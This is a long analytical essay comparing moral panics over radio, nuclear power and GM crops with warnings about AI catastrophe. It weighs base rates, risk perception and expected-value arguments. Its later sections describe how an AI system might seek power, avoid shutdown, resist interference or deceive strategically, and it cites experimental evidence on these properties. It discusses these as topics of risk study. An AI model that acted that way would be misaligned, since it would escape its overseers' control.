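# Moral panics about new technologies, from nuclear power to GM crops, and what they suggest about AI risk

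## What a moral panic is, and how to tell one from a justified alarm

A moral panic is public alarm about a supposed threat to society that is out of proportion to the evidence for it. The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term its modern meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how British newspapers, courts and politicians reacted to fights between teenagers at the seaside. Researchers have since applied the term to alarm about drugs, street crime, child abuse and immigration. They call a moral panic about a new technology a technology panic, or "technopanic".

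Outside sociology, people mostly use the term "moral panic" to dismiss a worry. *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) traces how a carefully defined concept became a stock reply to anyone who sounds an alarm. Commentators have given that reply to opponents of nuclear power and of genetically modified (GM) crops, and *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) now applies the term to artificial intelligence (AI). Whether the reply is fair depends on what calling something a moral panic implies.

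### Folk devils and moral entrepreneurs

In the early 1960s two British youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, got into a few skirmishes in seaside towns. Cohen wanted to know how the response came to be so much larger than the damage. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) describes the four groups of actors in his account. Journalists exaggerated what had happened, predicted worse, and made the words "Mod" and "Rocker" stand for menace. "Moral entrepreneurs", people who campaign to stamp out conduct they think wrong, took up the cause. Police, magistrates and politicians looked for more trouble, found it, and asked for stronger powers. The public, in whose name the others acted, accepted the basic press images but was also sceptical of them.

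The teenagers became what Cohen called folk devils, figures onto whom people project a wider unease. Adults in the 1960s had mixed feelings about their newly affluent society, and these teenagers seemed to reject everything their elders stood for. Garland thinks the essential feature of a moral panic is that those who lead the reaction treat the misconduct as a symptom of some larger decline. Parliament strengthened a forthcoming drugs law and introduced a law on criminal damage, though Cohen thought these measures were as much a ritual as an attempt to solve the problem.

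Cohen described a moral panic as a sequence of events, whereas in 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for identifying one. Critcher illustrates their approach with the American campaign over missing children, which grew rapidly after a stranger abducted and murdered a boy, Adam Walsh, in Florida in 1981 and led to two federal laws within three years.

| Criterion | What it requires | The missing-children campaign |
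|---|---|---|
| Concern | Worry about some group's behaviour rises, as polls, press coverage or lobbying show | Polls in the mid-1980s found widespread worry about child safety |
| Hostility | People treat the group as an enemy of respectable society | The enemy was the psychopathic stranger |
| Consensus | A good part of society agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's doing | Activists from feminists to the New Right joined in |
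| Disproportion | Concern exceeds what the objective harm would warrant | Campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children vanished every year |
| Volatility | The alarm flares up and dies down quickly | Interest fell from 1985, as journalists attacked the inflated claims |

Strangers do sometimes abduct children. Cohen pointed out that a moral panic can form around a real problem. The distortion and the scale of the response make it a panic.

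### Radio and the cycle of technology panics

Alarm about new media recurs so regularly that *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes it as a cycle with four stages. The name comes from Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever.

Orben's first stage is the creation of the panic, which she attributes partly to technological determinism, the belief that a device changes society by its own power and that nobody can do much to steer it. Radio is an example. Americans owned about 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had one, and their children listened for one to three hours a day. The head of the Child Study Association of America complained in 1935 that "no locks will keep this intruder out". In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that, of the hundreds of children aged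 6 to 16 she had studied, more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and that the heavier consumers were more nervous and ate and slept worse.

In the next stage, which Orben calls political outsourcing, politicians gain by standing up for children and hand the search for answers to scientists. Television is a better example than radio, because by Orben's account scientists played only a small part in the radio debate. An American government task force reviewed the research on television and named television violence a major contributor to violent behaviour, although important earlier studies had found no rise in aggression.

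Researchers then start from scratch, asking whether the device harms children in general. They discover that children differ, and move on to which children, which content and which circumstances. Radio research had got that far by 1941, when one study looked at how the effects varied with age. But the work is slow, and in the last stage, before it can guide policy, a newer device captures the public's attention and the research money, and the cycle starts again. After Preston's work on radio, researchers asked the same questions about comic books in the 1950s, and later about television, video games and social media.

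Orben argues that the research keeps starting from scratch because it lacks a theory. Each body of work grew out of a practical worry about one device, so what people learned about radio did not carry over to other technologies. She welcomes work on "affordances" as an exception, because it groups technologies by what they allow people to do, which lets researchers apply a finding about one to another.

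The cycle explains why such alarms recur, but not which of them were wrong. Orben defines a technology panic by how intense the worry is, without requiring it to be disproportionate. She also says these worries usually fade because something newer turns up, so their fading doesn't show that they were unfounded.

### Alarm about morals and alarm about physical danger

People worried mainly that novels, radio, comics and video games might make the young addicted, violent or depraved. With nuclear reactors and GM crops, they fear being irradiated or poisoned, which could happen to anyone, whatever their character. Warnings of an AI catastrophe are closer to this fear of physical harm.

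A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting atoms, and its fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. In a meltdown, the cooling fails, the fuel melts, and radioactive material may escape if the structures around it also fail. In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the containment building held most of the radioactivity. In April 1986, a power surge blew open a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power for cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three cores melted.

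A GM crop is one whose genes scientists have changed in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Some GM maize, for instance, carries a gene from a soil bacterium and makes a protein that kills certain caterpillars. Opponents have worried that such crops could harm the people who eat them, as well as wild plants and insects.

AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including loss of human control or human extinction. It does not include more immediate problems such as biased software or lost jobs.

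Cohen's model fits these cases less well. Garland distinguishes anxious disapproval of a moral threat from fearful uncertainty about a material hazard, such as nuclear disaster. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil. Critics of reactors and GM crops do have villains, but these are power utilities and seed companies, which can hire scientists and lobbyists, unlike the Mods at Clacton. Consensus is usually missing too. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar, who argued in 2001 for distinguishing moral threats from material hazards, described such disputes as contests between interest groups over scientific claims that are hard to settle. They also tend to last for decades, which doesn't fit the volatility expected of a moral panic.

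Garland warns against separating health fears from moral condemnation too sharply, since people who start out worried about their health often end up condemning a way of life. Still, opposition to reactors fits Cohen's model awkwardly, so someone who calls it a moral panic cannot rely on the whole model and is left with one criterion, disproportion.

### Dread, the unknown and the amplification of risk

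The usual technical measure of a risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills a thousand people equals a hazard that kills one person every year, because each has an expected toll of one death a year. Most people do not see these as equal. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviewed studies in which people characterised and rated many hazards, and found that two dimensions accounted for much of the pattern in their responses.

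A hazard scores high on "dread" when people think it is uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal, catastrophic, unfair in whom it harms, or dangerous to future generations. It scores high on "unknown" when they think it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. The course notes for Sacramento State's *Honors 101* give nuclear power as an example of a dreaded hazard and genetically engineered food as an example of an unknown one, but nuclear power scores high on both. In one early survey of 30 hazards, respondents rated it at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. They saw X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, as more familiar and much less dreadful.

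Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) write in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that the gap between lay and expert judgement in such results comes partly from bias and partly from legitimate concerns that the technical measure omits, such as whether people chose the risk and whether it falls on them fairly.

They asked why events that experts rate as minor sometimes have enormous consequences. News of a hazard passes through scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends, whom they call amplification stations. Each can strengthen or weaken the signal. Heavy coverage strengthens it, as do open quarrels among experts, drama, and symbols such as the mushroom cloud. People then act on what they have heard, and the effects spread. When Swiss authorities ordered the burning of 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, consumption fell by more than a quarter for every producer, including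 the French rivals who had at first been delighted. Their main case is Three Mile Island. They thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radioactivity released there, yet the accident devastated the utility, led to tighter regulation and reduced the operation of reactors around the world.

Part of the explanation is "signal value". A train crash can kill many people and change little, because everyone thinks they understand trains. A small mishap in a reactor suggests that the people in charge do not understand the machine, and that worse may follow. This inference is reasonable, because when a technology is young and has had few accidents, each one carries a good deal of information about how safe the technology is.

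People can also underreact to a hazard. Kasperson and colleagues list indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that the public of the 1980s was rather calm about. Garland, following Cohen's later work, calls this kind of failure "denial". It can lead to a missed alarm, in which people act late or never on a real harm despite warnings.

### Who decides what is proportionate

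The main objection to the concept is that judging whether an alarm exceeds the danger requires already knowing how large the danger is, which is usually what people are disputing. Someone who calls AI warnings a panic because the risk is small, and then cites the panic as a reason to think the risk is small, is arguing in a circle.

Sociologists have argued about this since the 1980s. In 1978 Stuart Hall and his colleagues called the British alarm over mugging a moral panic, and the criminologist P. J. Waddington later disputed their reading of the robbery statistics. Simon Watney, who wrote on the reaction to AIDS, made the broader argument that an analyst only ever compares the public's picture of a threat with his own. Garland rejects that argument for questions of fact, where he thinks careful use of data can come close to a reliable answer, but largely accepts it for moral judgements.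 On this view, physical hazards should be easier to assess because deaths can be counted. Counting works for hazards with a long record, but it helps much less with rare accidents or a catastrophe that has never happened.

The framework of Kasperson and colleagues doesn't provide a standard for judging when a reaction is excessive either. They deny that there is a "true" risk that people's perceptions can distort, and they count the social harm caused by the reaction as part of the risk. Taken literally, this means no reaction could be excessive. In practice they need a baseline, and they use expert assessment. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) still starts from events that technical experts rate as relatively minor.

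Goode replies that disproportion can be recognised well enough. He points out that the critics contradict themselves by saying both that concern and threat cannot be compared and that a given concern was a rational response to its threat. His clues to disproportion are horror stories that prove false, freak outcomes presented as typical, words like "plague" and "wildfire", and proposals to suspend constitutional guarantees. His test case is LSD in the 1960s. The chair of a New Jersey drug commission called it a greater threat than the Vietnam war, while alcohol, which harmed far more people, caused no comparable outcry.

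The comparison with alcohol is good evidence, because it sets one measurable harm beside another. The clues are weaker evidence. Heated language shows that people are frightened, but people also use it about real epidemics. Some of the clues also work only in hindsight. Goode's examples of false stories include the claim that LSD damages chromosomes, but that claim appeared in *Science* in 1967 and the detailed refutation came four years later. Goode thinks any reporter could have called an expert and learned that the study was shoddy. He may be right, but a parent who believed the claim in 1968 was hardly hysterical.

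Experienced researchers of moral panics have misjudged cases in both directions. Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade debunking social scares, set out to do the same with fears about child pornography on the internet, but concluded that the problem was substantial and neglected. Six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he and other specialists declined to call the American reaction a moral panic, even though it matched the model in most respects. Within a few years other writers were calling it one. Garland attributes the specialists' reluctance partly to uncertainty about further attacks and mostly to tact towards the dead.

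### Three tests

The charge of panic becomes something one can check if it is broken into three questions.

Whether an alarm was out of proportion should be judged by the evidence of its time, not by what happened later. A warning is a false alarm if the feared harm never came, or came on a far smaller scale, but those who gave it may have had good reasons. Someone can also exaggerate wildly and turn out to be right by luck. The standard should therefore be what informed people knew and disputed at the time, including how wide the range of serious opinion was.

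Judging whether an alarm changed policy or use requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the alarm. Much of the alarm over radio seems to have changed little, since sales climbed, but the alarm over comics in the 1950s helped bring in restrictive laws. Where a technology did stall, fear is only one possible cause, and money is generally another.

Working out whether an alarm did more harm than good means counting the harm that caution prevented, the benefits it delayed, and the effects of whatever people used instead. Whether the alarm was reasonable doesn't settle the question, because an exaggerated alarm can lead to useful safety rules and a reasonable one can lead to bad rules. According to Kasperson and colleagues, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks after Three Mile Island, and shutdown and restart are the riskiest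 phases of running a reactor.

Anyone who says that panic kept nuclear power or GM crops from people who needed them is answering yes to all three.

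## The view that AI warnings repeat earlier panics

On this view, people tend to fear new technologies more than they should, and the lasting damage comes from acting on that fear. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that the alarm about AI is the latest in a long line of panics and that all the earlier ones were mistaken. Its first examples are the *New Republic*'s 1964 announcement of an age of famine and the belief of some writers in the early 1970s that the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, half the number alive today. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, toxic pollution and global warming among the earlier ways industrial technology was supposed to destroy civilisation.

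A critic can dismiss such lists as cherry-picked. Other proponents make a stronger case by trying to explain why people keep making the same mistake.

### Fear appeals and threat inflation

Adam Thierer (2013) worked out a detailed version of this view while writing about the internet in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*. He was then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. He starts from the "fear appeal", an argument that describes a frightening situation, asserts that a course of action will bring it about, and concludes that nobody should take that course. In the cybersecurity debate, for example, the argument is that unregulated networks will lead to a catastrophic attack, so governments should regulate them comprehensively.

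Thierer calls such arguments fallacies, but a sound warning, such as not to mix bleach with ammonia, has the same form. His useful objections are to the premises. Using violent video games as his example, he asks whether the evidence shows any harm, whether something else (such as a child's upbringing) explains it, whether everyone reacts the same way, and whether a milder remedy than a ban would be enough.

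Thierer argues that bad premises spread through "threat inflation", a term from foreign policy for attempts by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. In the early 2000s some critics likened RFID chips, small radio tags that identify objects, to the biblical mark of the beast, and legislators in several American states introduced bills that never passed. When AOL and Time Warner announced their merger in 2000, one columnist warned of "new totalitarianisms". By early 2003 the company had lost $99 billion, and it soon dropped AOL from its name. Thierer complains that critics rarely answer for such predictions.

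He gives several reasons why the alarms recur. Parents forget that they survived the media that worried their own parents, and bad news sells. Companies stir up regulators against their competitors, as Google did against Microsoft and Microsoft later did against Google. People also overestimate how much a message will sway others, while thinking themselves immune. He thinks the alarms lead to suspicion between citizens, distrust of anyone who raises an alarm, neglect of more serious dangers, and controls on information.

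The policy Thierer most wants to prevent is a precautionary principle for information technology. The principle usually means that a lack of full proof of harm does not justify delaying protective measures. Thierer means a stricter version, which requires inventors to show that a tool is perfectly safe before anyone may use it.

He objects to the phrase "privacy Chernobyl" because even the worst data breach poses no direct threat to life or health. He treats Chernobyl as a real disaster and uses it to show how inflated the talk about privacy had become. Because his account is based mostly on harms that do not kill people, it needs further argument before it can be applied to a harm that might.

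In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) apply the account to AI. They list signs of panic in a piece of writing: quasi-religious language about end times, repeated references to films like *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and no mention of those controls' drawbacks. A prominent example is a 2023 article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors grant that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics argue calmly. They worry that extreme language pushes lawmakers into strict rules that stop useful inventions.

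Failure to mention costs is the strongest of these signs, because a careful author would weigh the costs. Apocalyptic language proves little, and the same is true of the heated language on Goode's list of clues.

The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* criticises Tristan Harris, a campaigner against harmful technology, for publicising the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction. The figure came from a single survey question that about 150 people answered, some 3 percent of the 4,271 experts contacted. This is a fair criticism of how Harris used the number, but a small sample does not show whether the true figure is higher or lower.

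### The four-stage panic cycle

In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (May 2023), Grady and Castro turned this kind of account into a four-stage cycle. They wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation. Orben's cycle centres on politicians and slow-moving research, while Grady and Castro put more of the blame on alarmists who raise money from fear, established industries that feel threatened, and journalists seeking readers.

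In the "Trusting Beginnings" stage, few people know the technology and fear is low. In "Rising Panic", campaigners, politicians and the press repeat ever wilder claims until only the most outrageous get noticed. "Deflating Fears" begins once the public has used the technology and found it worth having. By "Moving On", people ridicule the old fears and the alarmists have turned to a newer technology.

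Recorded sound is one of their examples. Thomas Edison's phonograph, invented in 1877, was at first too crude to threaten live musicians. As recordings improved, the composer John Philip Sousa predicted that singing would decline, and newspapers blamed jazz for suicide and murder. In 1927 a Heidelberg physician linked the jazz age to tooth decay. By 1942, when the American musicians' union banned its members from making records, more than half of the music on American radio was recorded. In one poll, 73 percent of Americans wanted legal action against the union. The union agreed to end the ban in return for royalties.

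Some of the musicians, however, had a valid complaint about money, and they got royalties as a remedy. Grady and Castro themselves say that Sousa raised a legitimate question about copyright but obscured it with exaggerations.

Their other examples are books and films. In the cycle's final stage the apocalypse never arrives, so the cycle can't account for a technology that did the harm people feared. It describes how a false alarm runs its course, but nobody can use it to tell a false alarm from a true one while the alarm is still rising. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage and asked policymakers to pause new rules aimed at it.

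### Old newspapers, Baptists and bootleggers

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the case more combatively in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published on the website of his firm, a16z, in June 2023. He argues that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He cites as evidence the Pessimists Archive, an online collection of old newspaper cuttings in which people worry about things that readers now take for granted.

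Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, quotes 1940s newspapers that called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned of "the monster in control". He groups AI with "Frankenfoods", a nickname for GM foods, and "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines might consume the world.

The cuttings are good evidence that confident people have feared harmless things, but they cannot show how often this happened, because a collection of foolish fears leaves out the warnings that came true. Tone is also easy to misread. Grady and Castro quote an 1878 *New York Times* piece proposing that someone deal with Edison using a "hemp rope", which sounds more like a joke than hysteria.

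Andreessen's account of who benefits from a panic borrows an idea that the economist Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists argued for the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because it shut down their legal competitors. The two groups did not have to conspire for this to happen.

In SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary of Andreessen's essay, the Baptists in the AI debate are the missionaries of the panic and the bootleggers are those who take advantage of it. An established AI company, for instance, might welcome a licensing rule that a start-up could not afford to meet. Andreessen also counts people paid by universities or think tanks to study AI risk as bootleggers. He expects the bootleggers to win, as he thinks they did after the 2008 financial crisis. In his account, reformers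 wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks captured the resulting law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and are now much larger.

This argument is about who gains from regulation and leaves open whether the danger is real. Andreessen allows that Baptists are sometimes right. The argument also applies to him, since his firm invests in AI companies that new rules might burden. He accepts that questioning motives is not enough, and he also argues that AI has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive. That claim needs evidence about AI, which old newspapers don't contain. He also asks what observation would falsify the fear of extinction, a question that the political scientist John Mueller approached differently.

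### Failed forecasts of nuclear war

Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, draws on past predictions about war. After the First World War, with its poison gas, the British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. The Second World War killed tens of millions, but armies hardly used gas on the battlefield and European civilisation survived. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving towards a nuclear third world war and that he believed nothing could prevent it. Ten years later the Cold War was ending with almost no fighting. Mueller says alarmists then turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and later to AI.

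These eminent people were wrong about what would happen, but it is harder to say whether they were wrong about the danger. Decades without a nuclear war are consistent with either a small risk or a large one that people managed or were lucky to escape. Mueller approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint prevented nuclear war, the warnings may have encouraged that restraint. The record is also one-sided, because no one would survive to document a correct forecast of extinction.

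Mueller thinks today's alarmists are cagier than Morgenthau. They give AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, so if humanity survives, they can claim to have been "90 percent right".

He is correct that survival would not refute them, but this holds for every probabilistic forecast of a single event. A dry day does not refute a forecast of a 10 percent chance of rain, and survival would not refute a 1 percent estimate of extinction risk either. It would count slightly against a 10 percent estimate. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that the 10 percent forecast is right and that there is no risk. Survival has a probability of 0.9 if the forecast is right and 1 if there is no risk, so after a safe decade that person's confidence in the forecast should fall from 50 percent to 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47 percent.

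People can test weather forecasters over many days by checking whether it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10 percent chance. They can't test forecasts of extinction this way, but they can check what the people making them predicted about nearer events. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, argues that a small group of experts has been right about AI for ten years, while those who dismissed it as hype were repeatedly wrong.

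In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) criticises "AI 2027", a scenario from April 2025 in which an AI exterminates humanity. One of its co-authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker points out that 2027, which the forecasters called their single most likely year, was about six weeks away when he wrote. However, the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would be stronger evidence against their timetable for AI progress than against their fear of extinction. Bregman's argument is limited for the same reason, because someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about what it will do.

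### The comparison with Covid

Two columns from September 2026 compare AI with COVID. In one, *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, Hammer (2026) calls AI doomsaying a "digital COVID" and also compares it to the Salem witch trials. He accuses Elon Musk, who had called for a slowdown, of seeking rules that would hold back competitors. He thinks a leader should resist a frightened majority and that an industry-wide shutdown would be suicidal. He accepts that some regulations are necessary, and gives the example of a chatbot telling a troubled girl how to harm herself.

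The comparisons to Salem and Covid support different conclusions. There were no witches at Salem, but Covid killed millions of people, and Hammer objects to the lockdowns, school closures and mask mandates. If AI resembles Covid, the lesson is about bad responses to a real threat. Hammer also cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI could "destroy humanity". Grady and Castro expected such fears to fade as people used the technology, but the fears evidently had not faded after three more years of use. Their cycle sets no dates, however, so its defenders can say that the peak is still to come.

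*‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) relies less on history. Lind argues that "There is no 'one' AI", only tools with particular uses in medicine, commerce or national security, and that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with the threats from each. One can accept this argument without believing that the alarm is baseless. The argument is strongest for misuse within a sector and weaker for the loss of control over a general-purpose system, because no sector's regulator is responsible for preventing that.

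### The argument in steps

Put together, these writers offer an argument with three premises and a conclusion, though few of them state all of it.

| Step | Claim | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most past alarms about new technologies were false | "What happened to public knowledge and acceptance"; "How often alarms about technology have been false" |
| 2 | Alarm about AI has the same features as those alarms | "The view that AI is a real danger and the comparison misleads"; "The view that alarm about AI serves the companies that build it"; "How AI warnings compare with those about reactors and crops" |
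| 3 | Acting on such alarms cost lives and wealth | "Whether fear stopped the building of nuclear power plants"; "What giving up nuclear power cost"; "How opposition to GM crops changed the law and what farmers grew"; "Golden Rice: what delayed it and what the delay cost"; "What worry about AI has changed so far" |
| 4 | Therefore people should discount the alarm about AI | "What the history supports and what it leaves open" |

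Proponents of this view cite nuclear power and GM crops to support the third premise. Freethink's *Technophobia has a body count* blames unfounded fears and personal beliefs for holding back clean energy, stem-cell research and GM crops that could have saved people's sight and lives, and concludes that "we all paid the price". The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* also cites limited nuclear energy as an example of what doomsaying about science can cause. Both claims assume that fear caused the delays and that the delays did more harm than good.

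In the evidence for the first premise, the false alarms and the damaging ones largely concern different technologies. The most quotable alarms were about novels, phonographs and jazz, but fear did little to stop their spread, and Grady and Castro say that policymakers of the time were unlikely to restrict them much. Fear may have done the most damage in the cases of reactors and GM crops, where the feared harm was physical and experts took at least some of it seriously. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to show that the damaging alarms were also false, which examples like jazz cannot establish.

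Even if all three premises hold, how much to discount the alarm depends on the base rate, the share of comparable alarms that proved false. If nine in ten had proved false, a new alarm would, without other evidence, have a one-in-ten chance of being right, which is the figure Mueller mocks.

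## The view that AI is a real danger and the comparison misleads

People who fear an AI catastrophe can accept that nine in ten past alarms were false and still think the world should act on this one, because a one-in-ten chance of human extinction would be frightening enough. They also regard that figure as only a starting point, since it leaves out everything known about AI itself.

### Judging the argument rather than its genre

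Evidence shifts a starting estimate according to how much better it fits one possibility than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that one alarm in ten is true, and that true alarms are five times as likely as false ones to come with arguments as good as those about AI. The odds that the AI alarm is true then rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36 percent. If false alarms come with such arguments just as often as true ones, the odds stay at 1:9. The record of past alarms is useful to someone who cannot assess the argument, but it does not replace assessing it.

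In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) say the past is a weak basis for playing down the danger of AI. They sort sceptics' arguments by the type of mistaken thinking involved and liken them to other kinds of scepticism about science. This method judges arguments by the category they fall into, as people do when they dismiss warnings about AI as another moral panic. Those who want the warnings judged on their merits should judge sceptics' arguments that way too.

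People who hold this view add that the usual list of foolish fears contains nothing like the fear about AI. Ben Landau-Taylor, the sceptic who wrote the Palladium essay on apocalyptic forecasts, agrees with them on this point. He looked for earlier cases and found no popular fear that trains, mass production or electric light would end civilisation. The nearest thing was a worry among some Victorian intellectuals that coal would run out, which the public barely noticed. Popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation began after the First World War.

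The comparison with trains is therefore poor, but sceptics have better ones. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactive fallout, and many people came to believe that a war could kill all life on Earth. Landau-Taylor considers the fear unfounded, because weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. If he is right, people could find that out by studying fallout, but not by looking at how earlier alarms turned out. He also says that people should evaluate each prediction of doom on its technical merits. His main complaint about the AI warnings is that the people making them slide from showing that a catastrophe is possible to announcing that it is near. They have to answer that criticism because it addresses the argument itself.

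### How people could lose control of an AI

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the case as a chain of premises and gave each a probability. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, restated the premises more plainly. In brief, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers build AI systems that do many important tasks at least as well as people and that can plan and act on goals.
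2. Some of these systems develop goals that conflict with human ones.
3. They seek power, because power helps them achieve those goals.
4. People fail to stop them and lose control permanently.

The third step relies on "instrumental convergence", the idea that certain means are useful for almost any end. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system that pursues any goal strongly enough will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference. An AI that aims to run a profitable company, for example, cannot do so once somebody has switched it off.

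Andreessen's objection that AI is not alive, and so cannot want to kill anyone, does not apply to this reasoning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that an AI must be conscious to be a threat. A chess program will take its opponent's queen even though it feels nothing about winning.

The argument holds only if all four of its steps are true, so their probabilities multiply. If each step has an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 41 percent chance. At 30 percent each, it has less than a 1 percent chance. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how moderate disagreement about each step can produce a fiftyfold difference in the probability of the whole argument.

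The move from the third step to the fourth is a weak point. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines an attempt by Turner and colleagues to support the argument with mathematical results about agents that keep their options open. A system might avoid shutdown to keep its options open without seeking nearly enough power to disempower humanity permanently. According to the paper, getting from avoiding shutdown to seeking that much power requires a further argument.

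People who think AI is different from reactors and crops point first to the possibility that it will act on its own goals and work around people trying to shut it down, which a failing reactor does not do.

They also argue that a failure might be irreversible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that says if someone activates a superintelligent AI before solving the problem of giving it the right goals, nobody will be able to regain control of it or change those goals. Engineers normally make technology safe by studying what went wrong and trying again, but on this view they could not do that after losing control of a superintelligent AI.

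They cite competition as a third difference. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes a race among American AI companies that Chinese models have intensified. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no pause followed. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and most of the danger remains.

Competition could also lead to a loss of control without any AI seeking power. Uuk and colleagues describe a "passive" form, in which organisations hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because their rivals do the same, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Utilities and seed companies compete too, but competition is more worrying with AI because there may be no second try. In most industries, when a firm cuts corners and has an accident, the others can learn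 from it.

### The argument from unequal errors

Someone may find all this unlikely and still favour precaution, because people who guard against a danger that isn't real lose whatever they spent or gave up to do so, while people who ignore a real one could lose everything. Druzin and colleagues note that most experts who warn of extinction say the risk is unclear and can't be ruled out, rather than that extinction is probable. The three lawyers argue that the milder form of the precautionary principle therefore obliges states to act under international law.

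The reasoning can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody takes precautions, *r* the share of that risk that a precaution removes, *L* the loss if the harm happens, and *C* the cost of the precaution. Doing nothing has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Taking the precaution leaves an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* and adds the cost *C*. Precaution therefore pays when

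*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose governments are considering whether to delay the most advanced AI by a year. In this invented example, 8 billion people are alive, the chance of extinction is 2 percent, and the delay would remove a tenth of that risk. It would also lead to 5 million deaths, because new medicines would arrive later. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.1 × 8 billion, or 16 million lives, so the delay would be expected to save more lives than it loses, even though there is a 98 percent chance that the catastrophe would never have happened and that people will later call the warning a false alarm.

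The answer is sensitive to each number, as a few changes to the example show:

| Invented case | *p* | *r* | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to delay (*C*) | Does the delay pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | 10% | 16 million | 5 million | Yes |
| The danger is less likely | 0.2% | 10% | 1.6 million | 5 million | No |
| The delay does little for safety | 2% | 1% | 1.6 million | 5 million | No |
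| The delay costs more lives | 2% | 10% | 16 million | 20 million | No |

Counting lives gives a death at 20 the same weight as a death at 90. It would be fairer to count life-years (one life-year is one year of one person's life), but the formula works the same way.

The obvious objection is that a large enough *L* can justify any precaution. If *L* includes everyone who might ever be born, it could be 10,000 trillion people. With a one-in-a-million danger and a precaution that removes 1 percent of it, the expected saving is 100 million lives. The rule would then justify a precaution that was certain to kill 99 million people. Precautions do sometimes kill people. Critics of the anti-nuclear movement say it caused deaths by leaving countries to burn more coal.

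One reply is that delaying AI could also raise the risk of extinction, because advanced AI might help people prevent some other extinction, such as one caused by an engineered pathogen. If delay raises that risk by *q*, then *L* cancels out, however large it is. Leaving aside its other drawbacks, the delay is then worthwhile only if *p* × *r* is greater than *q*.

Defenders of the rule also reply that nobody may simply assume a value for *p*. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could lead to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated the evidence for six of the eight as "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the danger but has serious limitations, often because the tests were artificial. Three of the paper's six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so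 they had little reason to play the evidence down. They rated the quality of the evidence without estimating a probability, and covered only systems available up to mid-2025.

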